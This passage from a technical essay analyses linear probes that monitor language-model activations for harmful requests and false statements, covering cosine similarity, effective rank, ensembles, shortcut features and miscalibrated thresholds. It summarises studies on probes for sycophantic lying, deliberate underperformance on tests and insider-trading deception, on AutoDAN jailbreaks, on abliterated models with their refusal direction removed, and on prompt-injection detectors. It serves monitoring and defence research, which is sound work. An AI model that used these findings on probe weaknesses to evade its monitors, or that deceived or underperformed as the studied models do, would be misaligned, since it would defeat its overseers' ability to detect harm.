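The probes' scores could have a mean correlation of 0.62 only if every probe's recall fell from 88% to 66% or less, and averaging the probes would still give at most 88% recall. The plain cosine similarity between probes can be low without this loss of recall. If 16 probes are all nearly as good as the best one but have low cosine similarities, they must differ mostly in weights that hardly affect the scores.

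Even the score correlation is an imperfect guide at a low FPR, because it depends on all the texts in a class, while false alarms come only from the highest-scoring benign ones. If the scores are jointly normal, two probes share about half of their false alarms at 0.5% FPR when their score correlation is 0.9, and about a fifth when it is 0.65. The overlap may be larger or smaller with real scores, so evaluators should also count the shared false alarms directly.

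### Do weighted cosines work on real probes?

The most extensive evidence comes from probes that detect whether a statement is true. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, wanted to know why such probes work on some kinds of falsehood and fail on others. They mainly used Llama-3.3-70B and checked their key findings on smaller Llama and Qwen models. Each probe was a logistic regression on the average activation of the model's response at layer 33. They trained and tested the probes on ten datasets:

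- Five cover different types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Four of them have about 1,200 statements each, half of them false, and the ethical set has about 4,000.
- One covers sycophantic lying, in which the model gives up its own answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.
- One reverses the usual expectation. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violates the request and counts as the lie.
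- Three come from earlier deception research, in which models lie about insider trading, deliberately underperform on a test or play a dishonest role.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type of data. Probes trained on any of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on the inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth, which is below chance, probably because its training data labelled true statements as lies. A single probe trained on all the datasets performed well on every one.

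The plain cosine similarity between most pairs of probes was near zero, whether or not they transferred. For example, the probe for definitional truth had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements, while the sycophancy probe had 0.60 on definitional ones. Ying and colleagues then calculated how well the plain cosine and the cosine weighted by the test data's covariance predicted a probe's AUROC on another dataset. *R*², the share of the variation in AUROC that a straight-line fit explains, was 0.98 for the weighted cosine and 0.56 for the plain one. In simulations with five different data distributions, *R*² was at least 0.957 for the weighted cosine and between 0.012 and 0.553 for the plain one.

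The relationship also depends on the language model's training. In the Llama-3.3-70B family, probes for four of the types of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the version without chat training and 0.62 in the chat version. Their directions were also more similar to those of the sycophancy probes in the version without chat training. Measurements on one version of a model may therefore not hold for another.

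*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, tested the relationship on 24 datasets, adding gender classification and general language tasks such as sentiment analysis. Across eight combinations of model, layer and subject, *R*² was between 0.935 and 0.994 for the weighted cosine and between 0.06 and 0.72 for the plain one. Most of the advantage disappeared when the weighting used only the variance of each entry and ignored the covariances between entries, with *R*² falling from 0.936 to 0.002 on the general language tasks. Rescaling each entry to the same variance before training is therefore not enough to make the plain cosine reliable.

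### Why the prediction is so accurate

The follow-up also proves why the relationship is nearly linear. Both studies weight the cosine by the total covariance, which includes the difference between the two classes and the variation within them. The weighted cosine is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores over true and false statements together, which is high whenever both probes separate the classes well.

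Suppose the reference probe is the best linear probe for the test data and separates its classes almost perfectly. The weighted cosine between it and another probe then depends only on the other probe's separation *d*:

weighted cosine = *d* / √(4 + *d*²)

AUROC also depends only on *d* and equals Φ(*d*/√2). Both curves rise steeply and then level off, so plotting one against the other gives an almost straight line until AUROC nears 1. The last column adds recall at a low FPR, which the studies did not measure.

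| Separation | Weighted cosine with the best probe | AUROC | Recall at 0.5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 66% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 92% |

When the weighted cosine rises from 0.83 to 0.89, AUROC hardly changes, but recall rises from 66% to 92%. The weighted cosine may therefore not predict recall at a low FPR as well as it predicts AUROC (*R*² = 0.98).

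The prediction also has limited practical use, because it requires a reference probe trained on labelled examples from the new dataset, and anyone who has those examples can measure the old probe's AUROC on them directly. The result is more useful as an explanation, because it shows that the thousands of dimensions in which activations barely vary can hide a real similarity between probes.

For an ensemble, the within-class covariance is the relevant one. *R*² fell from 0.98 to 0.83 when Ying and colleagues used it instead of the total covariance, but this does not make it a worse measure. With the within-class covariance, the weighted cosine between a probe and the best linear probe equals the ratio of their separations. AUROC levels off as the separation grows, so plotting it against this ratio gives a curve, which a straight line fits less well.

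The choice of covariance makes almost no difference on live traffic, because harm is rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and both probes have a separation of 3, the harmful requests add only about 0.0009 to a within-class score variance of 1. The correlation between two probes' scores is then almost the same over unlabelled traffic as over benign requests, so developers can measure it without labelling requests or estimating the millions of covariances between activation entries.

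### Right angles between probes that do the same job

Like Roger's experiment, the truthfulness study by Ying and colleagues found several probes at right angles to each other that perform the same task. They applied iterative nullspace projection to all the datasets together, and each of the first five directions had high accuracy in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading.

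As in the earlier two-entry example, these five directions need not represent five separate signs of truth.

After removing the general directions, the researchers trained new probes on one domain at a time. Many of these probes had high accuracy in their own domain but were close to chance in the others. They were orthogonal to the general directions, which were also orthogonal to one another, so a cosine similarity of zero between two probes doesn't show whether both work across domains.

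The two kinds of direction also affected the model's answers differently. The researchers shifted activations along each direction in Llama-3.1-8B and measured the log-probability of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones on 1,024 factual questions. Shifting along the domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, whereas the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the questions tested only factual knowledge, which may have favoured the domain-specific directions.

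## What does effective rank measure, and why can it grow with the number of probes?

Effective rank summarizes the cosine similarities within an ensemble as one number, roughly how many dimensions its probe directions use. The term has several definitions, which can give very different values for the same probes. Under two common ones, effective rank grows almost in proportion to the number of probes whenever each direction has a component that the others don't share, even if that component is only noise. So the rise that Gupta and Jenner reported between 16 and 128 probes is not by itself evidence that the larger ensembles detect more kinds of harm.

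### Singular values and the Gram matrix

If we stack *N* probe directions as the rows of a matrix, its ordinary rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows. For trained probes this is almost always *N*, because activations have thousands of dimensions and a probe adds one to the rank if it differs even slightly from every combination of the others. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, point out that a tiny change to a matrix can change its rank.

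Singular values measure how much the probes use each dimension. We first find the direction whose squared cosine similarities with the *N* probes have the highest sum. The square root of that sum is the largest singular value, *σ*₁. We repeat the search among directions at right angles to those already found to get *σ*₂, *σ*₃ and so on. Because every probe direction has length one, the squares of the singular values add up to *N*.

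The squared singular values are also the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, the *N* by *N* table of inner products between directions. All the measures below therefore depend only on the pairwise cosine similarities. For two probes with cosine similarity 0.65, the eigenvalues are 1 + 0.65 = 1.65 and 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. The direction midway between the two probes accounts for 82.5% of the total, and the direction in which they differ accounts for the rest.

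### Four definitions of effective rank

The last column of the table applies each definition to these two probes.

| Measure | Definition | Two probes at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy rank | exp(−Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*), where *pₖ* = *σₖ* / Σ*σⱼ* | 1.87 |
| 95% energy rank | Fewest *σₖ*² that add up to 95% of the total | 2 |
| Participation ratio | (Σ*σₖ*²)² / Σ*σₖ*⁴ | 1.41 |
| Stable rank | Σ*σₖ*² / *σ*₁² | 1.21 |

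Roy and Vetterli introduced the entropy rank in *The Effective Rank* (2007) because they wanted a version of rank that could vary continuously. It treats the singular values as shares of their total and measures how evenly they are spread. Effective ranks of this kind all equal the ordinary rank when the nonzero singular values are equal (*Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix*, 2021). Otherwise, they differ in how much weight they give to the small singular values.

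The same name can refer to two different calculations. Roy and Vetterli used singular values, but *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) gives their formula with eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are the squared singular values, so using them in the formula gives much less weight to dimensions with small singular values. This lowers the entropy rank of the two probes from 1.87 to 1.59.

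### The same overlap with more probes

Suppose an ensemble has *N* probes and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.65. The direction that all the probes share gives the Gram matrix one large eigenvalue, 1 + 0.65(*N* − 1). The parts unique to each probe give the other *N* − 1 eigenvalues, which are all 0.35. For 16 probes, the large eigenvalue is 10.75 and the 15 small ones add up to 5.25.

| Measure | 16 probes | 64 probes | 128 probes |
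|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy rank | 12.9 | 51.9 | 105.9 |
| 95% energy rank | 14 | 55 | 110 |
| Participation ratio | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Stable rank | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The entropy rank would grow more slowly if it squared the singular values. With 128 probes, the singular value is 9.1 for the shared direction and 0.59 for each of the 127 private dimensions. The private dimensions make up 89% of the sum of the singular values, but only 35% of the sum of their squares. With squares, the entropy formula gives 4.6, 7.9 and 10.3 for the three ensembles, so the rank still grows.

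The energy rank grows for a different reason. The shared direction accounts for about 65% of the total, so reaching the 95% threshold takes most of the private dimensions, however many there are. With a threshold of 65%, the energy rank would be 1 for all three ensembles.

The participation ratio and stable rank hardly grow because the largest eigenvalue dominates them. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2015), in *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, derived the participation ratio for equally correlated neurons while studying recordings from rats. With *c* for the common cosine similarity, the same formula applies to probes:

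participation ratio = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*c*²)

It cannot exceed 1/*c*², which is 2.4 at a cosine similarity of 0.65. The stable rank cannot exceed 1/*c*, which is 1.5 at the same similarity.

This calculation does not depend on what the private parts detect. They could respond to different kinds of harm or contain only traces of random starting weights, and all four measures would be the same. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, points out that for data in general, these measures do not separate signal from noise, and adding noise raises them. The highest values come from probes that have learned nothing. For example, 128 random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a participation ratio of about 124.

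The entropy and energy ranks can also miss real structure. Suppose 64 probes fall into four groups of 16, with a cosine similarity of 0.65 within each group and zero between groups. This might happen if each group detected a different kind of harm.

| Measure | 64 probes in one group | 64 probes in four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy rank | 51.9 | 51.8 |
| 95% energy rank | 55 | 55 |
| Participation ratio | 2.3 | 8.7 |
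| Stable rank | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The participation ratio and stable rank are four times as high with four groups. Similarly, Mazzucato and colleagues found that the limit on the participation ratio for neurons is multiplied by the number of clusters. But a high participation ratio doesn't prove that such groups exist. Wehner and Fritz's ten probes, whose average cosine similarity was 0.25, could have a participation ratio of up to 6.4, although they differed only in their random training samples.

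### Subtracting the average direction

Some researchers subtract the average of the probe directions from each one before computing the rank. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) distinguishes the centred participation ratio from the uncentred one. When all pairs of probes have the same cosine similarity, subtracting the average removes the shared direction and leaves *N* − 1 equal eigenvalues. For 128 probes with a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.65, this raises the participation ratio from 2.3 to 127 and the stable rank from 1.5 to 127.

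This affects a result in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), which trained six probes on small open-weight models, one for each of six moral themes such as care, fairness and loyalty. After the average direction was subtracted, it took five components to explain 90% of the variance at every layer. Five is the maximum for six centred directions, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, and six directions with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.95 would also reach it. The result therefore doesn't rule out a collapse into a single moral direction, although Reblitz-Richardson argues that it does. The measured average cosine similarity of about 0.22 to 0.27 does rule out a collapse.

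### What would a rank need to be compared with?

An effective rank is hard to interpret without knowing what rank the same training produces when there is nothing more to find. One possible baseline is to train the same number of probes without a penalty, each on a bootstrap sample of the texts. If the penalised probes have no higher rank than the baseline probes, the penalty has added no more variety than random sampling does.

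Changing the amount of data helps to identify sampling noise. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied linear classifiers that distinguish examples of a concept from randomly chosen ones. They proved that, with the concept examples fixed, the variance of the weights is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples. They found the same pattern in experiments on images, text and tables.

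Suppose unpenalised probes differ from one another only because of sampling noise, and more data halves the variance of that noise. A cosine similarity of 0.65 then rises to 0.79. For 128 probes, the participation ratio falls from 2.3 to 1.6, but the entropy rank falls only from 106 to 95, so the entropy rank would be a poor way to detect the improvement. Lasting differences between the probes would not shrink with more data.

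Shuffled labels are a stricter baseline for an ensemble with a penalty. Researchers would keep the activations, the penalty and the training procedure, but assign the harmful and benign labels at random. All the probes should get the same shuffled labels, as they all share the real ones. If the effective rank is as high as it was with the real labels, the penalty and the activations can produce it without any information about harm.

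*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used this control for a different purpose, to check directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The real directions shifted the model's behaviour the intended way by 0.124 on average, while directions from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

Shuffling labels needs care when there are few texts. *SteerCheck* (2026) warns that a direction computed from randomly relabelled pairs can still be related to the real one. With ten pairs, random relabelling typically preserves about a third (1/√10) of the original difference between the classes, sometimes with its sign reversed. Giving each shuffled label to equal numbers of harmful and benign texts avoids this.

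### Computing the rank on scores

Even a well-chosen baseline for the weights can't show whether the probes make different errors, because large differences in weights may hardly affect the scores. Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing the cosine similarities in the Gram matrix with score correlations over texts of one class. The two probes in the earlier example had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and a score correlation of 0.99. Their stable rank is 1.82 for the weights but 1.005 for the scores.

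If every pair of probes has the same score correlation, averaging equally good probes multiplies their separation by the square root of the scores' stable rank. An average of 128 probes with a score correlation of 0.65 therefore performs only about as well as 1.5 probes with independent errors. When the correlations vary between pairs, averaging multiplies the separation by at least the square root of the stable rank. The measure is useful here because it depends on the largest eigenvalue, which measures the error that the probes share most strongly and that averaging cannot remove. Del Giudice considers it too insensitive for most purposes because it ignores the other eigenvalues.

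For the maximum rule, researchers should compute the rank separately over harmful and benign texts, because a high rank is useful only over the harmful ones. Each set should contain many more texts than there are probes. Del Giudice explains that small samples exaggerate the differences between eigenvalues and make the effective rank too low.

Researchers can also count the dimensions that several probes share. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes a standard method, which Horn introduced in 1965. The permutation version shuffles each probe's scores independently across the texts, which preserves their distribution but removes the correlations between probes. It then counts each eigenvalue of the real correlation matrix that exceeds the 95th percentile of the corresponding eigenvalue in the shuffled data, stopping at the first that does not. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated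 Metacognition* (2026) applied the same idea to yes-or-no judgements by different language models, shuffling each model's answers 100 times.

With enough texts, the eigenvalues of shuffled scores are all close to 1. The method would therefore count one dimension for 64 probes with a common score correlation of 0.65, and four dimensions for probes in four unrelated groups. It would miss a kind of harm that only one probe detects, because detecting it creates no correlation with the other probes. A dimension that passes the test could still reflect something other than harm, such as text length.

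### A study of 55 categories of harm

A low effective rank needs to be interpreted as carefully as a high one. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 categories of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons, and found that the set of directions was almost one-dimensional. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated most of the experiments on Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

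Each probe learned to distinguish ten harmful prompts from ten safe ones. The harmful prompts came from CategoricalHarmfulQA, a dataset of harmful questions sorted by category. The safe prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and were used for every category. The probes read each layer's attention output at every token. On held-out data, they averaged about 90% accuracy and an AUROC of about 0.97.

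These scores are less impressive than they look. The test set was a tenth of the data, which is only two prompts per category if the researchers split the data by prompt. If they split it by token, the test tokens came from the same prompts as the training tokens.

The 95% energy rank of the 55 weight vectors was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. Shah and colleagues concluded that the harmfulness subspace, which these vectors span, is low-rank. The vectors for Qwen also reached rank 1, but only at lower energy thresholds.

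If the weight vectors all have length one, this result requires them to be very similar. The largest eigenvalue must be at least 95% of 55, or 52.25. With the same cosine similarity *c* for every pair, it equals 1 + 54*c*, so

*c* ≥ (52.25 − 1) / 54 = 0.949

If the cosine similarities vary, their average can be slightly lower, but not below 0.90 as long as all the probes point to the same side of the dominant direction.

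However, the published formula uses the raw weight vectors without scaling them to length one, so longer vectors count for more, and in principle a single one could determine the result. Suppose 55 vectors are all at right angles to one another and 54 of them have length one. The last would need a length of about 32 to bring the 95% energy rank down to 1. Such an extreme difference is unlikely here, because all the probes had the same training settings and similar amounts of data. The vectors probably point in similar directions, but we can't calculate their average cosine similarity from the rank alone.

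The study also did not subtract the average direction. If every pair of the 55 directions had a cosine similarity of 0.95, their 95% energy rank would be 1 without subtracting the average and 52 after subtracting it.

The small differences between the probes do not seem to reflect the kinds of harm. Shah and colleagues grouped the weight vectors by similarity and compared the groups with the dataset's broader categories. They measured the agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random grouping. The index averaged 0.0003 across the layers and never exceeded 0.072.

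The highest-scoring words in another set of prompts support the same conclusion. The weapons probe at layer 16 and the data-theft probe at layer 19 shared nine of their top ten words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

### Rank 1 does not mean one useful direction

Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes still had a mean accuracy of about 87% and an AUROC of about 0.96. Their weight vectors were also similar to one another, with an energy rank of 1 at a threshold of 84% in every layer. At least two shared directions therefore separated the harmful prompts from the safe ones. The original probes had an energy rank of 1 because training chose similar directions for all of them, even though the activations contained another direction that worked.

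The new probes also do not show that harm has two separate signs. As with iterative nullspace projection, part of the same class difference can remain, especially with only 20 prompts per probe.

To test the probes on unfamiliar data, the researchers combined all 55 with the maximum rule and ran them on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The mean accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On Llama, the ensemble classified most of the mathematics problems correctly at nearly all layers, but missed many harmful requests at the early and late layers. It missed more harmful requests on Qwen.

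This is weak evidence about ensembles in general. The study did not compare the 55 probes with a single probe trained on all the categories, and it did not fix the false-positive rate. Harmful requests are also much easier to tell apart from mathematics problems than from the borderline benign requests that cause most false alarms in practice. If the directions are almost identical, the maximum rule could add little coverage.

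### Removing the directions and steering along them

The researchers also tested whether the directions affect the model's behaviour. They gave Llama 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and used another model, Llama Guard 3, to classify each answer as safe or unsafe. To check the model's usefulness, they measured its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Directions removed from Llama's activations | Safe answers | MMLU accuracy |
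|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 55% |
| All 55 | 91% | 51% |
| Dominant direction only | 91% | 60% |

The two removals each changed the number of safe answers by only two in 100, well within sampling error. Shah and colleagues see the similar effects as support for the low rank, but effects this small would look similar whatever the rank was.

Steering had a much larger effect. The researchers subtracted a multiple of the dominant direction from the activations at five layers, then rescaled each activation to its original length. At the best steering strength, all of Llama's answers to the JailbreakBench prompts were safe, with a small loss of MMLU accuracy. The researchers also tested steering against AutoDAN, an automated method that rewrites harmful prompts to get past a model's safeguards. Steering reduced the attack's success rate from 94% to 50%, but on Qwen the attack succeeded every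 time with or without steering.

Steering along the dominant direction can therefore change Llama's answers, but removing that direction hardly changes them. Steering strongly along a direction can push activations outside their normal range, so its effect doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses that direction to represent harm. Shah and colleagues did not report the effect of steering by the same amount along random directions or directions from shuffled labels, which would help show whether the effect is specific to the dominant direction.

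### Could the shared benign prompts explain the shared direction?

All 55 probes had the same kind of benign text, which could make their directions similar in two ways. One is by chance, if the probes share the same benign prompts. Suppose harmful and benign prompts had the same activations on average, and each probe pointed from the mean benign activation in its sample to the mean harmful one. Each direction would then be the sampling error of ten harmful prompts minus that of the benign ones. If every probe used the same ten benign prompts, half of the variance would be shared, and the average cosine similarity between probes would be about 0.5, compared with about zero if each probe had separate benign prompts.

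Chance alone therefore cannot explain a cosine similarity near 0.95. In this simple model, reaching that value requires a systematic difference between the harmful and benign prompts whose squared length is 18 times the sampling variance of each mean. The difference could be harm or anything else that distinguishes CategoricalHarmfulQA questions from Alpaca instructions, such as length, phrasing or subject matter.

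The small samples make such a strong common cause more likely. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measured how quickly directions stabilize as the number of examples grows, using the mean difference between paired activations in Llama 2 7B for 36 datasets. With 100 pairs, the direction usually had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one computed from 500 pairs, and with 150 pairs the similarity was above 0.95.

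If the error is independent noise, two directions computed from separate sets of ten pairs would have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to 0.4 in a dataset that only just reached those values. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but probes for 55 different kinds of harm agree more closely than this, which is surprising. A large difference in format between the harmful and benign prompts would easily explain it.

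For Reblitz-Richardson's moral probes, by contrast, each theme had its own neutral sentences, matched to the moral ones in length, structure and topic. The average cosine similarity between themes was only about 0.26. Probes for a set of non-moral concepts, built in the same way, averaged 0.013, so comparing content with neutral text doesn't by itself explain the overlap between the moral probes. The study used different models, and moral themes rather than harmful requests, so it can't show how much of the overlap in the 55-category study came from the benign prompts. But it shows that related categories can have much less similar directions when their benign texts are matched.

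Resampling the prompts would not settle the question, because a difference in format would appear in every sample. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) makes this point about directions for chemical properties, which were highly stable under resampling but could still reflect confounding factors. A better test would be to train probes on harmless categories, such as cooking and travel, with questions in the style of CategoricalHarmfulQA as one class and the same Alpaca prompts as the other. If those probes pointed in nearly the same direction as the 55 harm probes, the shared direction would mostly reflect the format of the questions. Giving each harm category its own matched benign questions would then show how much the harm probes still overlap.

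## Do overlapping directions show that the model's concept of harm has been captured?

Overlapping directions show only that the probes agree. Probes trained on the same texts will agree on whatever separates the harmful texts from the harmless ones, which could be harm, but could also be the phrasing of a question or the full stop at the end. Even a probe that responds to harm may read something that the language model computes but does not use.

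To say that an ensemble has captured the model's concept of harm is to make three claims. The first is that the probes' directions agree, which cosine similarity and effective rank measure. The second is that the scores follow harm even when the features that accompanied it in training are absent. Testing this requires texts built differently from the training texts. The third is that the model itself uses what the probes read, and testing that requires an experiment that changes the activations. The second and third claims don't require the first. In the truthfulness study by Ying and colleagues, five orthogonal directions all separated true from false statements well.

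### The case for a single direction

The best evidence that one direction is enough comes from Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. They tested eight small models on safety benchmarks in areas such as finance, law and education. For each area, they picked the layer that best separated safe from unsafe prompts, then trained a linear probe on 500 examples.

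They measured performance by F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged texts that are unsafe). On Llama-3.2-3B, F1 was about 0.99 for finance, 0.98 for law, 0.8 for social media and 0.74 for ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting implicit hate speech. If half of the ToxiGen texts were toxic, flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.67.

These results show that one direction is often enough within one area. Ermellino and colleagues fitted a separate direction for every area and every language, so the results don't show that the same direction detects all harm.

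They also report a causal test, but it measures only the probe's output, not the model's behaviour. They subtracted a multiple *α* of the probe direction from the activations of unsafe prompts and ran the same probe on the result. Nearly all the prompts switched to "safe", while shifting along random directions had almost no effect. Both results follow from the formula for the score, so a probe trained on shuffled labels would pass this test too. Subtracting *α* times the probe direction lowers the score by exactly *α*‖*w*‖, so a large enough *α* switches any "unsafe" text to "safe". A random direction is nearly at right angles to the weights, so shifting along it hardly changes the score.

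### Related directions for different kinds of harm

In an exploratory study of the open model Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace found several related directions instead of one. They examined 39 versions of the model saved during training, from the random starting weights to the finished chat model. For each of seven BeaverTails categories, they computed the direction from the mean activation on ordinary Alpaca instructions to the mean activation on up to 1,000 harmful prompts.

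The directions for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime, and drugs and weapons were close together. The direction for privacy violations was the furthest from the rest, and those for hate speech and discrimination were in between. The seven directions never merged into one, which is consistent with harm having a shared component plus a separate part for each category.

However, the same arrangement already appeared in the untrained model, which could not have had a concept of harm. Even with random weights, activations depend on which tokens a text contains, so categories with similar vocabulary get similar directions. The largest changes came early in training. The overlap after training could reflect learned meaning, shared vocabulary or both.

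Maruyama and Pace also measured every direction from the same benign prompts, so part of the overlap could come from a difference in style between the two datasets, as in the 55-category study.

The detection results also suggest that the early directions relied partly on vocabulary. At the earliest checkpoints, the directions had an AUROC of about 0.9 on new prompts from the same datasets, but this fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 when a language model reworded the test prompts to avoid the training vocabulary. The AUROC on the reworded prompts rose as training progressed and was high in the finished models, so the later directions seem to detect more than vocabulary.

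Recognising harm is also different from refusing to help. Llorente-Saguer reports that Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal, at different token positions, by steering three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Llorente-Saguer's own study supports the distinction with "abliterated" models, which other developers had modified by removing the direction that produces refusals from the weights. The AUROC of probes for harmful requests differed by at most 0.003 between these models and the ordinary chat versions. A probe trained on whether a model refuses may therefore find a different direction from one trained on whether the request is harmful.

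### A direction that depends on the method

Llorente-Saguer also found that the direction depends on how researchers turn a text's many activations into one vector. The study covered 12 models from four families, most with about a billion parameters or fewer. Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions, and 100 benign ones from Alpaca. The test also included two benchmarks of harmful prompts that were not used for fitting, and benign prompts that contain alarming words.

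The best method had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at 1% FPR. A simpler method, the difference between the class means, had an AUROC of 0.975 but caught only 70.6%. The two methods' directions were 9° apart on average (a cosine similarity of 0.99), although the angle varied widely between models. Two directions can therefore overlap almost completely and still differ by nine percentage points in recall at 1% FPR.

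On the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of summarising a prompt. Max-pooling takes the highest value of each activation entry across all tokens, while last-token pooling uses the activation just before the model begins its answer. The two harm directions were 73° apart (cosine similarity 0.29), but each still detected harm in vectors produced by the other method, with mean AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.94.

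Llorente-Saguer then removed the last-token direction from the vectors and fitted new directions. With max-pooling, AUROC changed by at most 0.02. With last-token pooling, it fell by 0.19 to 0.40, for example from 0.999 to 0.601 on the Llama model. Removing the direction found with one pooling method can therefore leave detection with the other almost unchanged.

The 73° angle is not good evidence that the model has two concepts of harm. A max-pooled vector combines entries from different tokens and usually matches no activation the model computed, so the same feature could produce different directions in the two kinds of vector. Llorente-Saguer accepts that the measurements can't distinguish one feature seen in two ways from two separate features. But the result does show that we can't assume the direction a probe finds is the model's only representation of harm.

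A large angle doesn't necessarily make a probe useless, either. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The direction between the mean safe and mean unsafe prompt had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts like those the probes were trained on.

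If activations varied equally in every direction and rotation were the only cause of loss, a probe would keep a share of the class separation equal to the cosine of the rotation angle. For the reasoning models, that share would be 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Some of the rotation was probably in dimensions that hardly affect the probe's scores. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

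Larger rotations can reduce a probe's recall, especially at a low FPR. In Llorente-Saguer's study, chat training rotated the harm direction of Gemma-3 by 73°. The base model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.922 on the chat model, but its recall at 1% FPR was 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for the chat model's own direction.

### What else separates harmful from benign texts

All the AdvBench prompts in Llorente-Saguer's study ended with a punctuation mark, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts. A classifier that used only this difference had an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before training the probes, but other shortcuts are harder to notice.

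*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases. The probes exceeded 98% accuracy on texts from familiar datasets, and the word counter exceeded 95% in most cases. So high accuracy on such data is no evidence that a probe has learned more than vocabulary.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions in a different style, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as benign. The probes had evidently learned much about how the harmful prompts were phrased. Some of the first replacements were unnatural,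 which may have contributed to the errors, but the probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of natural questions such as how to kill a Python process.

The language models themselves did much better. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of each dataset correctly. This suggests that a model can distinguish harmful prompts from safe ones even when a probe on its activations fails to. It doesn't prove that the activations the probe read contained the missing information, because asking the question may cause the model to compute something it otherwise would not.

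A probe can also detect the topic or source of a text. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, trained one probe on an early layer of Vicuna-7B and another on a middle layer. The early-layer probe separated harmful from benign prompts with an AUROC of only 0.643, but it separated two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866. The middle-layer probe detected harm better, with an AUROC of 0.933, though it also separated the harmless collections at 0.792.

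The clearest demonstration of a shortcut involves a different threat, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied six open models working as agents in simulated applications. Standard probes detected that the agent had just read an injection with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. But a classifier reached 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers about the conversation, such as the current step and the length of the latest document, and no text or activations.

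It could do this because the injections appeared at predictable points and made the documents longer. Testing on held-out data could not reveal the problem because the test conversations had the same structure as the training ones.

### Thresholds that fail on new text

A threshold that gives a low false positive rate on one collection of benign texts can give a high rate on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of a collection of general instructions, then applied it to other texts.

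| Texts | Flagged by the middle-layer probe | Flagged by the early-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions, as in calibration | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Benign prompts matched to the harmful ones | 26% | 7% |
| Benign prompts that sound harmful | 15% | 1% |
| Harmful prompts | 89% | 21% |

The middle-layer probe is a much better detector than the early-layer probe, but more than a quarter of the matched benign prompts scored above its nominal 1% threshold. The early-layer probe raised fewer false alarms mainly because it flagged few prompts of any kind.

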